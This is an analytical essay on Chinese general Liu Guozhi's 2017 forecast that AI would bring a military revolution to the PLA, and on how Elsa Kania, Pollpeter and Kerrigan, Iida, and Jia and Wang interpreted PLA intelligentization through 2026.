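# Liu Guozhi's 2017 interviews on artificial intelligence and China's military

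## Liu Guozhi, his office and Chinese military thinking on AI before 2017

In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a physicist who headed the top science and technology body of China's armed forces, forecast in interviews that artificial intelligence would lead to a "profound military revolution" and give those forces a chance to overtake their rivals. He first said this in March, four months before the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The American analyst Elsa Kania (2017) quoted him at the start of the main chapter of *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, and foreign writers on Chinese military AI have cited his words ever since. His office gave the forecast much of its weight, because he had a say in what the armed forces researched, while many of the Chinese officers who write about future war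 teach at military academies.

### The officer and his post

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and includes all services, such as the navy and air force. The Central Military Commission (CMC), a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. Liu directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission (the Commission).

Liu came to the post from weapons research. According to China Daily's *Liu Guozhi* (2022), a short official-style biography, he earned three degrees at Tsinghua University, the last a doctorate in 1992, and pioneered high-power microwave technology in China. This technology produces bursts of energy strong enough to disrupt or burn out electronics. He directed the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, commanded the China Nuclear Test Base and became deputy head of the PLA's General Armament Department, which managed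 weapons development. The biography lists no work in computer science. By 2022 he was a research fellow at the PLA Academy of Military Science and had proposed hypotheses about the physics of biological neural networks, but in 2017 he spoke about AI as a physicist and a manager of military research.

Liu was also a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and the headline of his March interview identified him as one. In October 2017 he joined the Party's Central Committee. He was still an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2022. In August 2026, Caixin Global's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported that two successive heads of the Commission, Liu and Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, had lost their places in the national academies without an official announcement.

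The Commission rose in status shortly before Liu's interviews. Until the reforms of 2015 and 2016, it belonged to the General Armament Department, one of four general departments that ran the PLA's daily business. Xi's reform replaced all four with 15 departments, commissions and offices directly under the CMC, including the Commission. The PLA announced the new structure on 11 January 2016. Saunders, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Appendix*, a guide to the structure from the US National Defense University, describe the Commission's job as advising the PLA's leaders on weapons development and bringing the armed forces together with the defence industry. Liu, its director since 2014, kept his post through the move.

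Western accounts often liken the Commission to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that pays universities and companies for risky, long-range research. Kania wrote more cautiously that the Commission, together with a new CMC committee for guiding military research, would exercise high-level leadership over research and might serve a function "roughly analogous" to DARPA's. Both the Commission and DARPA look beyond the next generation of weapons. But DARPA's programme managers choose projects, fund them and can end them, while the duties that Saunders and colleagues list for the Commission are mostly advice, guidance and liaison. A separate body, the CMC's Equipment Development Department, handles research, development, testing and procurement. Some of the money for military AI under the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 went through that department and through the equipment departments of the individual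 services. Liu could therefore influence the research agenda, but his forecasts were not evidence that a weapon had been ordered.

The Commission's other large task was military-civil fusion (军民融合), China's national policy of sharing technology, people and resources between civilian and military bodies. Xi took charge of a Party commission for it in early 2017. That August, Liu's Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a plan for fusion in science and technology. The policy mattered especially for AI because private companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were ahead of the arms makers in the field. Some private companies had already begun to work with the military. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, for example, received a licence to do business with the PLA in 2014. But Kania reports that the PLA had tended to buy from the established defence industry and that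 private firms had trouble meeting its standards.

### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese military theorists divide modern war into stages according to what decides it. The Japanese defence researcher Masafumi Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), traces this scheme through *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 work from the PLA Academy of Military Science that names materials, energy and information as the essential elements of war. Mechanized war depends on materials and energy, with engines, armour and explosives used to destroy the enemy's people and equipment. In informatized war, information becomes critical. Networks link the services in joint operations, and a cyberattack can paralyse an enemy's chain of command without physical destruction. The PLA calls building its forces around information technology and networks "informatization"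 (信息化), and China's 2015 defence white paper made "informatized local wars" the basis of military preparation. The next stage is "intelligentization" (智能化), in which AI becomes central to military power.

An aerial search for missile launchers along a coast illustrates the difference. In a mechanized force, an aircraft photographs the coast and returns with the film. Interpreters study the prints, and the commander learns hours later where the launchers were. In an informatized force, a drone transmits video as it flies, and the command post sees it within seconds, next to radar tracks and intercepted signals. But people still have to watch the screens, and each new sensor gives them more to watch. In an intelligentized force, software would search all the feeds at once, mark the likely launchers and suggest which unit should strike them, and the commander would approve or refuse. Kania gives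 a similar explanation for the PLA's interest in AI. Informatization had made processing data a problem in its own right, and AI seemed likely to do that work at scale and at machine speed.

Major General Wang Kebin, a former director of the General Staff's Informatization Department, described a parallel sequence in a 2015 article in the journal *China Military Science*. He wrote that an "information revolution" had passed through digitalization (数字化) and networkization (网络化) and was now reaching intelligentization. In the coastal flight example, these stages correspond to turning the film into a digital file, sending the file over a network, and using software to interpret it.

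Wang treats AI as the last step within informatization, whereas in the longer sequence it can open an age of its own. An army that sees AI as the top layer of its existing networks can improve them step by step, while one that expects a new age may have to rebuild its units and doctrine. PLA writers still disagreed on the question in 2018 and 2019. Iida quotes two instructors at the Army Infantry College who in 2018 called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war, and a group at the National Defense University who that year compared the coming change to those brought by gunpowder and the steam engine. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a middle position in 2019, saying that AI belonged to information technology and that whether it would revolutionize war depended on how far it developed.

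Liu's language suggested a clean break with the past. A military revolution (军事革命) is a change in technology, organisation and ways of fighting deep enough to alter what makes an army strong. English-speaking analysts also translate the Chinese term as "revolution in military affairs", and some distinguish between the two expressions, but the distinction means little in PLA writing.

### Why AI had the PLA's attention

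The PLA had been late to the previous military revolution, still struggling to complete its mechanization while American forces built their way of war around sensors, networks and precision weapons. Kania found that, because of this history, Chinese officers feared another "generational gap" with the United States, the "powerful adversary" against which they measured their forces. They also worried about a technological surprise attack. Xi had told the PLA to close the gap as quickly as possible and to innovate in military theory as well as technology.

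AI looked like a field in which China could take the lead. Chinese researchers had published more papers on deep learning than Americans since 2014, and Chinese teams dominated the 2016 ImageNet contest, a leading test of image recognition. The phrase for this hope, which Liu used in his March interview, was "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车), a driving metaphor for passing a leader at a moment of change. But the evidence was mixed. LinkedIn figures for early 2017 showed about 50,000 filled AI positions in China against 850,000 in the United States, and China lagged in chips for running AI. LinkedIn surely undercounts Chinese workers, but Kania also judged the country's shortage of AI specialists to be serious.

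Chinese enthusiasm for military AI was also partly a response to American announcements. In November 2014 the Pentagon announced what became known as the Third Offset strategy, an effort to preserve the US military lead through AI, robotics, autonomous systems, advanced computing and big data. It was called the third because the United States had twice before tried to offset Soviet numbers with technology, first with nuclear weapons and later with precision weapons and stealth. PLA researchers followed the strategy closely, and the uses of AI they projected resembled the American ones: unmanned weapons, support for commanders' decisions, and the extension of human stamina, skill and intellect. They also studied Deep Green, a DARPA programme of the 2000s that tried to generate courses of action for a commander and predict their results.

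In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese game that many specialists had thought computers would take years longer to master. Several high-level Chinese military meetings on the result followed. On 2 April, less than three weeks after the last game, *China Military Science* published a summary of one workshop under a title that linked the match to the "intelligentization" of military command and decision-making. One Chinese commentary that Kania quotes likened the board to the battlefield and the player to the commander. The comparison suggested that a machine able to beat a champion at Go might one day help to plan a military campaign, or plan one itself.

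The analogy is imperfect because a commander sees only part of the battlefield, and the enemy tries to distort that view. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Kania noted that the PLA might struggle to collect and share the data on its own and foreign forces needed to train military algorithms. The PLA also lacked recent combat experience, so war games and simulations were a natural place to start.

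### A discussion already under way

The idea of an AI revolution in war appeared in print before AlphaGo's victory and more than a year before Liu's first interview. On 28 January 2016 *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, published Pang Hongliang's article "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". Its title combined "intelligentization" and "military revolution", the two terms on which Liu later based his forecast. Kania cites the article as an example of the PLA's study of the Third Offset in a June 2017 piece for The Strategy Bridge, whose title begins with *数字化* ("digitalization").

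Chen Hanghui went further on 18 March 2016, three days after the match in Seoul ended. Writing for *China Military Online*, he raised the prospect of a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), a word Kania later used in the title of her report. Futurists use it for the moment when machine intelligence outruns human understanding. On the battlefield, it means the point at which combat moves too fast for human thought. If both sides let software detect, decide and fire, a commander who insists on approving every shot slows his own side and gives the enemy the initiative. This creates pressure to move people from "in the loop", where each decision waits for them, to "on the loop", where they supervise and keep ultimate authority. In the most far-reaching versions of this idea that Kania found in PLA writing, intelligent machines do most of the fighting and humans remain as planners, administrators and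 commanders.

In August 2016 the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which handles operational planning, also wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* of AI's "tremendous potential" in command and called for its use in a new joint command system. In January 2017 Yuan Yi asked in a *China Military Online* headline whether AI would command future wars, and Li Daguang wrote for the state news agency Xinhua that AI was opening the door to intelligentized warfare. Liu's interview appeared in *PLA Daily* on 7 March. Others had already worked out his argument in journals and newspaper columns, but now a lieutenant general responsible for military science was making it.

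Academics at the PLA's National Defense University told Kania that they knew the concept of intelligentization, and some had begun to teach it, but she found no coherent theory and no formal PLA strategy for AI. Some Chinese writers warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should choose its uses according to operational needs. Not everyone expected machines to replace people, and Liu called human-machine hybrid intelligence (人机混合智能), which combines human and machine judgment in one system, the highest form of future intelligence. PLA authors had borrowed much of this vocabulary from American writing, often without defining it. The terms did not specify how much of the judgment in such a system would remain human once the fighting sped up.

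## What Liu said in March and October 2017

Liu made his forecast in a *PLA Daily* interview in March 2017, and the state broadcaster CCTV carried his views again in October. English readers know his words mainly from Kania's translations. The two occasions are easy to confuse because Liu used the image of overtaking on a bend both times. Kania also dates one of his best-known remarks to March in one publication and to October in another.

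### Dates and wording

The March interview was headlined 人工智能将加速军事变革进程, or "Artificial Intelligence Will Accelerate the Process of Military Transformation". Kania dated it to 7 March in her June article for The Strategy Bridge. One note in her November report gives 17 March, but the web address beside it contains "2017-03/07". Other notes in the report date the national AI plan to 20 August, beside an address with the correct date, 20 July. The "17" is therefore almost certainly a slip. The National People's Congress was in its annual session on 7 March, and two days earlier Premier Li Keqiang had mentioned AI in the government's work report for the first time.

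The October item appeared on the news site Sina on 22 October, during the Communist Party's 19th Congress. Its headline was 刘国治中将：军事智能化发展是我军弯道超车的战略机遇. *Minds at War* (Kania 2020), an article on the PLA's interest in brain science and biotechnology, translates the main part as a claim that military intelligentization is a strategic opportunity "for our Military to Turn Sharply to Surpass". The last four words translate 弯道超车, overtaking on the bend. In 2017 Kania had translated the same phrase as "change paradigms" and explained the driving image in a footnote. That earlier translation omits the implication that a rival is ahead. Liu did not coin the phrase, which *PLA Daily* had used in a headline about defence technology on 30 June 2016.

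The date of Liu's remark about human-machine hybrid intelligence is uncertain. Kania's 2017 report attributes it to the March interview, but her 2020 article attributes it to the CCTV item, in a quotation that also includes the forecast of a profound military revolution. Liu may have repeated himself, or CCTV may have reused the March text. His list of four military changes and his warning about disruption certainly date from March, because Kania had published both by June. Only the headline can be securely dated to October.

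### From a scientific revolution to a military one

In March, Liu said that the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution" and that rapid advances in AI were opening an era of intelligentization. He said AI would speed up a transformation of the armed forces that was already under way and lead to a military revolution. It would fundamentally change how they organise units, how they operate, what equipment they have and how they generate combat power.

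Kania translates the first of these changes as "military units' programming", which makes little sense. The Chinese word was probably 编成, "force organisation", meaning which units a force contains and how they fit together. It is pronounced the same as 编程, "computer programming", so one wrong character in the Chinese text or a misreading in translation would explain the odd phrase. "Force organisation" also fits the rest of the list, which doesn't otherwise cover the structure of units.

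An aerial search for missile launchers along a coast, which is not Liu's example, illustrates what each change might involve. Suppose that a reconnaissance unit has forty people who study video and ten who fly drones. Once software does the first sorting, the unit's organisation changes, because it may need only ten analysts but will also need technicians to maintain the software and its data. The unit may then change how it operates by replacing one drone on a planned route with thirty that divide the coast among themselves and regroup when one finds something. That would also change what equipment is worth buying, since many cheap drones that share information may be more useful than a few expensive aircraft.

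"Generation of combat power" is a PLA term for how an army turns people, weapons and training into the ability to fight. Crews in the older unit improve by flying more exercises, while engineers in the newer one can retrain the recognition software on last week's video and send the improvement to every drone overnight. Good data and good engineers therefore become as important as flying hours. This is the most far-reaching of Liu's four changes because it alters how an army improves as well as what it owns.

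If AI fundamentally changed all four things, "military revolution" would be a fair name for the result, but it is hard to show that AI will do so. An army could buy the thirty drones and keep its old units, methods and training, which would give it better equipment without a revolution. In the passages Kania quotes, Liu predicts the changes but doesn't explain what would force an army to make them together. He also gives no date beyond "on the eve", so a slow start could not prove him wrong.

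### Hybrid intelligence and shared technology

Liu did not expect the revolution to leave machines in sole charge. In the 2020 translation he says that combining artificial and human intelligence "can achieve the optimum". On a modest reading, he means a division of labour in which software finds the launchers and an officer decides whether to strike. Kania connects the remark with brain science and with brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn signals from the brain into commands for a machine. Her reading has some support. By 2020 the Commission was funding work on military brain science and human enhancement, and researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had used brain signals to operate a robot and drive a vehicle. But Liu's sentence mentions no such device, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a plan for soldiers with implants.

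The combination may also not always be best. After AlphaGo it was hard to see what a human partner could add at Go. Liu's claim is more plausible for war, where information is missing or false and the aims may change during the fighting, but even there a person may be too slow for some tasks, such as shooting down an incoming missile. Liu's formula leaves open which decisions to automate. In April 2019 Yuan Yi and two other PLA writers distinguished in *PLA Daily* between tactical decisions, which would eventually need automation, and strategic ones, which humans had to control.

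He was more practical about where the technology would come from. In March he called for "shared construction, shared enjoyment, and shared use" (共建、共享、共用) between the military and civilian sides, with unified standards and no duplicated work. If an army laboratory and a private company each label a million aerial photographs, one of them has wasted its money, and if their labels are incompatible, neither can use the other's work. Kania found a single Chinese report of one early case of sharing, a testing ground for self-driving cars intended for both military and civilian vehicles. The PLA's former Shenyang Military Region, next to North Korea, used translation software from the company YaTrans.

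Sharing works best when the military task closely resembles the civilian one. An intelligence office can use civilian translation software almost unchanged. A shopping centre's face-recognition program has to be retrained to recognise a launcher under camouflage netting, and the company that wrote it probably has no pictures of launchers. Common standards would help with that only if the PLA collected the pictures and agreed to release them.

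### Overtaking and closing the gap

Later accounts of Chinese military AI often describe a gap with the United States. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a study from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, write that intelligentization has opened a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the generational gap, or even to gain disruptive ways of fighting that change the rules of war. Narrowing the gap is the lesser ambition, since a follower can do it by copying the leader and still be behind. In Liu's metaphor, the follower ends up in front.

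In Kania's 2017 report, the words "closing the gap" come from Xi, who spoke about military innovation at a Politburo meeting on 29 August 2014. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges innovation in "new military revolution"* (2014), he told the meeting that the revolution had brought China both opportunities and challenges. In Xinhua's Chinese report (2014), he asks the PLA to replace the fixed thinking of mechanized war with that of informatized war, and to think in terms of joint operations instead of single services. Informatization is the stage before intelligentization, and Xi was speaking a year and a half before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Kania writes that he wanted to close the gap with the United States, but she doesn't include the United States in the quotation, so that part may be her own explanation.

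Liu also does not name the United States in any remark that Kania quotes. He probably had it in mind, since PLA officers measured their forces against America's and the metaphor requires a car in front. But a writer who has Liu saying that AI will narrow the gap with the United States is attributing to him Xi's verb, "narrow," and Kania's reference to the United States.

For a follower to overtake the leader, the leader's old advantages must lose much of their value, the leader must be slow to adapt, and the follower must have the new technology and be able to use it. Liu argued most fully for the first condition. If AI changes how armies organise, fight, equip themselves and improve, a fleet built for older methods is worth less. But this may not hold for the advantages the United States had. Its forces already had the sensors and networks that produce data for AI, while the PLA was still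 building its own. Better software could make those networks more valuable and extend the American lead.

In the remarks Kania quotes, Liu gave no reason to expect a slow American response, and the Third Offset strategy was by then more than two years old. Kania offers a possible reason. The US military had been cautious about autonomous systems on legal and ethical grounds, especially in decisions to use force, and she found relatively little PLA discussion of such limits. This caution might slow the Americans in building weapons that choose their own targets, but it would hardly stop them from using AI to study images or plan repairs.

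Liu warned his own side, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" The warning applies equally to the United States, which was in the lead. If American officers believed it too, they would speed up their own efforts at the same time. It is a good argument against standing still, and it is as much about the danger of falling further behind as about the hope of getting ahead. But it is not a reason to think that China would gain more from the change than the United States.

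The case for Chinese technology was stronger, though most of the evidence came from others. Chinese and American researchers had about equal numbers of papers accepted at the 2017 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading conference in the field. In November 2016 Chinese television reported that a swarm of 67 fixed-wing drones had broken an American military record. Kania also cited the precedent of Soviet theorists, who were the first to see how information technology would change war, but the United States had better technology and gained the advantage. She judged that in 2017 the PLA had the technological prerequisites but was still working out how to fight with them.

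### The national plan, the Party Congress and a note of caution

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan set the goal of making China the world's "premier global AI innovation center" by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion. It listed human-machine hybrid intelligence, swarms and brain-inspired computing among the research priorities. For defence, it called for AI in equipment, in support for commanders' decisions and in "military deduction" (军事推演), which covers planning, war-gaming and simulation. It also called for military and civilian bodies to build and share resources together, much as Liu had urged in March.

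The similarity does not show that Liu shaped the plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology had announced a national AI project in February, and the *South China Morning Post* reported on 12 March that a national plan was coming. An Weiping had also written about deeper military-civil fusion in *Global Times* in January. Liu was speaking for a policy that already had support elsewhere in the government. The plan was mainly about research and industry, with defence as one use among many, whereas Liu was forecasting a change in war itself.

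The Party then adopted part of Liu's vocabulary. In his report to the 19th Congress on 18 October, Xi called on the armed forces to "speed up the development of military intelligentization" (加快军事智能化发展). Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel writing in the American journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, states that the congress did not mention the concept, but the Chinese text of Xi's report contains it. The official English version has "intelligent military" instead, which may explain the mistake. CCTV's headline on 22 October used the same Chinese words for the development of military intelligentization and added Liu's metaphor of overtaking. By then Liu, who had been ahead of the Party's published line on AI in war in March, was explaining what AI could do for the PLA.

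Xi's phrase was still only one clause in a long passage on the armed forces, with no date or target of its own. According to a Xinhua report of 20 October 2017, the goals with dates were for the PLA to basically complete mechanization and make major progress in informatization by 2020, basically complete its modernization by 2035, and become a world-class force by mid-century. When Liu spoke that month of overtaking in the age of AI, the PLA was three years from its deadline for basically completing mechanization.

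On 29 September the PLA's own *China Military Online* had already published "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence" (人工智能热的冷思考), in which Li Renbo and Huang Jin warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA had to choose its uses. Li did not oppose the technology, and in July he and Tian Qiong had published an article on how AI could help small, scattered units. Kania mentions ideological work and psychological counselling among the uses proposed for such units. Li's September advice was to choose among uses, and Liu's warning to disrupt or be disrupted does not help an officer with a limited budget do that. Also on 29 September, the PLA Air Force's equipment department announced a competition for intelligent drone swarms.

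## How Elsa Kania and other analysts read the forecast, 2017 to 2021

Liu's forecast reached English readers as part of an argument about American policy. Kania wanted the United States to prepare for a China that could match it in military technology. Liu's talk of revolution and overtaking was strong support for her argument because he was a general in charge of military science. She first used his interview in a June 2017 article for The Strategy Bridge, then again that November in *Battlefield Singularity*, at greater length and with more doubts.

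In her June article, Kania introduced Liu by claiming that "at the highest levels, the PLA recognizes" the shift to intelligentized war. An interview with one lieutenant general is weak evidence for that. In her November report, she wrote that the PLA "appears to recognize" the shift and "may have" a unique opportunity, which she had stated as fact in June. The report also includes Liu's metaphor of overtaking, his advice against duplicated work and his remark on hybrid intelligence, none of which are in the article.

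### From weak points to open competition

Kania's main argument in the report is that the PLA was changing how it hoped to beat a stronger enemy. Since the 1990s it had worked on "trump card" (杀手锏) weapons, which strike at weak points in American battle networks. Jiang Zemin, then chairman of the CMC, asked for the weapons that "the enemy is most fearful of". Kania expected the PLA to continue this approach with AI, for example by using drone swarms to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences. But she thought it was also starting to compete in innovation itself, in fields where the United States had no settled lead. She credits this idea partly to conversations with another analyst, John Costello. Liu's metaphor suited the idea well, and she applies the metaphor directly to the United States in her conclusion.

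Her figures show a large civilian AI effort with obvious gaps. China had filed 15,745 AI patent applications by late 2016, the second-highest total in the world, though Kania warned that quantity did not prove quality. China ranked only seventh in LinkedIn's count of filled AI jobs, and its specialists had less experience than their American counterparts. China also expected to hold 20% of the world's data by 2020 and 30% by 2030, but the military value of that data is less than its volume suggests, because records of online purchases cannot train a program to recognise submarines.

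These numbers don't measure the PLA's own ability, but Kania linked them to it through military-civil fusion, which she thought could give China a structural advantage. The Chinese state could push companies, universities and the armed forces to work together, while the Pentagon had to persuade Silicon Valley to cooperate. DeepMind had reportedly made Google agree, as a condition of the sale, to keep its research out of military use. In late 2016, by contrast, a Beijing university and a private firm founded an institute for intelligent military equipment with support from naval, army and missile-force organisations.

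An institute's founding is little evidence of what it will deliver, and Kania conceded that Chinese companies might not always want to work with the military. The PLA's former General Armament Department had, however, used video equipment from Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, to record and analyse training exercises. This is better evidence because the PLA was using a commercial product for a real task, although that use was far from a revolution in war.

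Kania wanted the US government to spend more on basic research. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's funding for intelligent systems by 10%, to $175 million. She also wanted the Pentagon to study the PLA's work more closely and to support talks with China on the risks of military AI.

### Humans in or out of the loop

The most disputed part of Kania's reading is that the PLA might be readier than the US military to take people out of the decision loop. She based this on the PLA's command culture, in which senior officers tend to keep decisions to themselves, and modern communications have made this easier. In what the PLA calls "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), a senior commander gives orders directly to a unit several levels down, bypassing the officers in between. Kania took this as a sign of distrust. In June she reasoned that leaders who doubted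 their subordinates might welcome machines in their place, and might not share American worries about human control. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary behind the Third Offset strategy, made a similar prediction about authoritarian governments in general.

But commanders who don't trust junior officers may not trust computer programs either. Kania added this objection in November, noting that the PLA kept its most important missile and space forces under the CMC's direct control. AI could also embarrass the Party, as Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after their replies criticised it, with one calling it corrupt. And a force that turned to AI because its people were poorly trained would need better-trained people for the new systems. We can therefore infer little from command culture, since it can explain enthusiasm for autonomous weapons and reluctance to use them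 equally well.

Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, and she cited the preference for hybrid intelligence in Liu's interview as support. Ten pages earlier, she had opened her main chapter with his words about a coming revolution. A reader who knows only his line about a profound military revolution would not guess that he belongs with the moderates on autonomy. Her executive summary, however, says that the PLA could prove less averse to removing humans from the loop. Kania's two statements about the PLA are compatible if the first is about the next few years and the second about a more distant war at machine speed, such as Chen Hanghui's "singularity".

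Kania called her analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative". She noted that there was no official AI strategy and that the PLA's technical officers might see the subject differently from its commanders. She also doubted that there was any consensus on taking humans out of the loop.

### Liu's forecast with Xi's authority

Kania next set out her case to an official American audience on 7 June 2019, when she testified on "Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence" before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She no longer needed Liu as evidence that intelligentization mattered to China's leaders, because Xi had called for it himself at the 19th Party Congress. The hearing dealt with trade, technology and military-civil fusion, so the policy Liu had promoted was now a subject of American economic policy too. The following month, China's defence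 white paper stated that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". The phrase was still cautious, since the same sentence described war as evolving towards informatized warfare.

Kania's 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, "Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs", has Liu's central term in its title. She argued that the PLA wanted to surpass the US military by seizing the initiative in this revolution, the same ambition she had found in Liu's metaphor of overtaking. The biggest change since 2017 was the idea's standing in China, where the Party leader and the government, in a white paper, had both endorsed it. Their endorsement established intelligentization as a goal but did not determine what the PLA would build or how it would fight.

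### Two surveys of PLA writing

Other analysts looked beyond individual officials by reading many Chinese authors at once. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) collected 52 articles published between 18 October 2017, the day of Xi's speech, and 1 December 2020. They searched for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", then coded each article by theme. *PLA Daily* supplied 69% of the sample, and authors from the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote over a quarter of it.

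Most of these authors never defined intelligent warfare. Human-machine teaming was one of their most common themes, appearing in 34 of the 52 articles. Most writers wanted people to stay in command. Some cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that humans are the decisive factor in war, and others argued that machines lack the creativity to outwit an enemy. A minority expected war to become so fast and complex that machines would replace people completely. The majority view is close to Liu's, but many of the same writers would leave people with only limited control at the tactical level. In one version, humans choose the targets and the mission, and the weapons then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves.

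The study also tests Kania's idea that AI might appeal to the PLA as a way to compensate for weak officers. Chinese military writers complain of the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. None of the 52 articles proposed AI as the remedy. *PLA Daily* may be an awkward place to suggest replacing officers with software, but the complaint is already public, so the absence of such proposals is some evidence against Kania's idea.

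Iida, at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, read much of the same press and also found no agreed doctrine. Chinese writers used at least three terms for shared decisions by humans and machines, and only one of them contained Liu's word "hybrid" (混合). Iida expected the vocabulary to settle once the PLA agreed on how to divide the work between them. He cites another Japanese scholar, Asano Ryo, who found PLA theorists keener on intelligentized war than practitioners, who were more cautious. Most important, Iida saw no sign by 2020 that the PLA was forming units or deploying equipment specifically for intelligentized war. China had shown unmanned systems at its 2019 National Day parade, but he thought the PLA would concentrate for now on winning informatized wars.

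Both surveys searched for the phrase "intelligent warfare", so they mostly miss officers who think AI is a distraction from work such as tank maintenance and are unlikely to write about it. Iida found nobody who argued that AI would have only a minor effect on war, but this may reflect where he looked as much as opinion in the PLA. The disagreements over human control are more informative, because the choice of articles doesn't explain them and they occurred after Xi had endorsed the general goal.

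### A better informatized force

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, two civilian scholars in Beijing, rejected the idea of a new age of war. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020) describes AI as a tool for processing data under clear rules. They write that it does well at tasks with definite limits and a measurable result, such as image recognition and Go. They then ask what such a tool would change in an informatized force, from single weapons up to whole battles.

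For a single weapon, AI mainly saves training time. A fighter pilot needs about five years of training, at a cost of $3 million to $11 million, while an air force can copy a trained program into every new drone. Cheap drones also make it possible to build a network that is harder to disable. Present forces depend on a few critical points, such as an early-warning aircraft, whose loss can cripple the rest. In a swarm, many drones share the same functions, so the survivors can carry on. Greater numbers also add firepower. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, so three times as many drones could match an enemy whose weapons were each nine times as effective. Finally, AI speeds up the cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. In an American simulation in 2020, an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five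 fights to none.

Jia and Wang still call AI an "enabler" (赋能器) of informatized war and describe the result as "informatization plus specialised intelligence". They argue that a large military would continue to depend on airfields, radar stations and command centres, which an enemy could still destroy, and that a program could not turn every question of strategy into a game with fixed rules. They therefore decline to rank AI with gunpowder, machinery or the computer.

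Yet Jia and Wang's account covers the same four areas as Liu's forecast. They too expect AI to change equipment, force structure and the conduct of operations, and they call it a new source of combat power. The dispute is largely about how deep these changes must go to count as a revolution, and Liu never named a threshold. Jia and Wang have the more careful argument, but part of it has aged because AI in 2026 handles far more open-ended work than the rule-bound tasks they had in mind. Their point about airfields and command centres does not depend on AI being limited to such tasks, and it has held up better.

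Jia and Wang also sharply criticise arguments based on AlphaGo. In May 2016 Yuan Yi had claimed in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that the program's success showed computers could imitate human intuition and inspiration, and had inferred that military command would change. Jia and Wang object that he generalised from one sensational case without asking how the technology worked. The same criticism applies to several of the PLA articles that Kania collected in 2017, which also draw conclusions about warfare from AlphaGo's success at Go.

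### From a newspaper interview to policy

Liu's interview is good evidence of what a senior official wanted the public and his colleagues to hear, but weaker evidence of what the PLA had decided. He also had an institutional interest in forecasting a technological revolution, because one would make his Commission, which guides military research, more important. Kania warned that the PLA's services might use intelligentization to compete for resources, and it is fair to suspect Liu's Commission of the same, though he may also have believed what he said.

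Articles by military academics show which ideas are in circulation, but they take little effort to write. Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that their sources may not reflect official policy or the technology the PLA is developing. An author's rank does not make him a reliable guide to military technology. One writer in their sample, citing unnamed media reports, repeated a story that American forces had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007.

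Spending is better evidence, because the money could have gone to something else. Kania could not produce a credible total for Chinese spending on military AI. She named areas of PLA-funded research, including the control of drone swarms and decision aids for fighter aircraft, but for many of these projects she offers her sources only on request, so a reader cannot check the amounts or who paid them. Equipment that troops already had would be stronger evidence still. The closest case in her report is a command system from Liu Zhong's team at the National University of Defense Technology, which some units had received by December 2015, at least for trials. State media praised it as an "external brain" for commanders, but Kania could not establish how much AI it contained.

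Some Chinese claims were also meant for foreigners. In August 2016 a missile designer told *China Daily* that China's future cruise missiles would have "a very high level" of AI and automation. Kania writes in a note that publication in English suggests a Western audience. Such a statement may be true, but it can also serve to deter an enemy or attract a customer. She found no technical details to test it against.

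When Chinese and American writers describe the same future war, they may agree only because they have read each other's work. Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, wrote the preface to Kania's report. A group under Zhu Qichao, a PLA strategist whose articles Kania cites, translated Scharre's book on these weapons for a Chinese edition published in 2019. Jia and Wang rely on that translation, and most of their examples of AI in combat are American experiments.

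## How the forecast has fared, 2022 to 2026

When Xi opened the 20th Party Congress on 16 October 2022, he mentioned intelligentization three times, by Takagi's count. In his report, he told the PLA to study the patterns of "informationized and intelligent warfare", adding the kind of war Liu had forecast to the kind the PLA was already preparing for. The PLA's goal for 2027, which the Party had announced two years earlier, calls for the "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Chinese theorists had treated these as successive stages, but the PLA no longer has to finish one before starting the next, which makes its progress harder to judge. China has not published the goal's main requirements, according to the Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025).

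By August 2026 Liu's successor at the Commission, Zhao Xiaozhe, had also left the post.

### What the PLA has fielded, bought and shown

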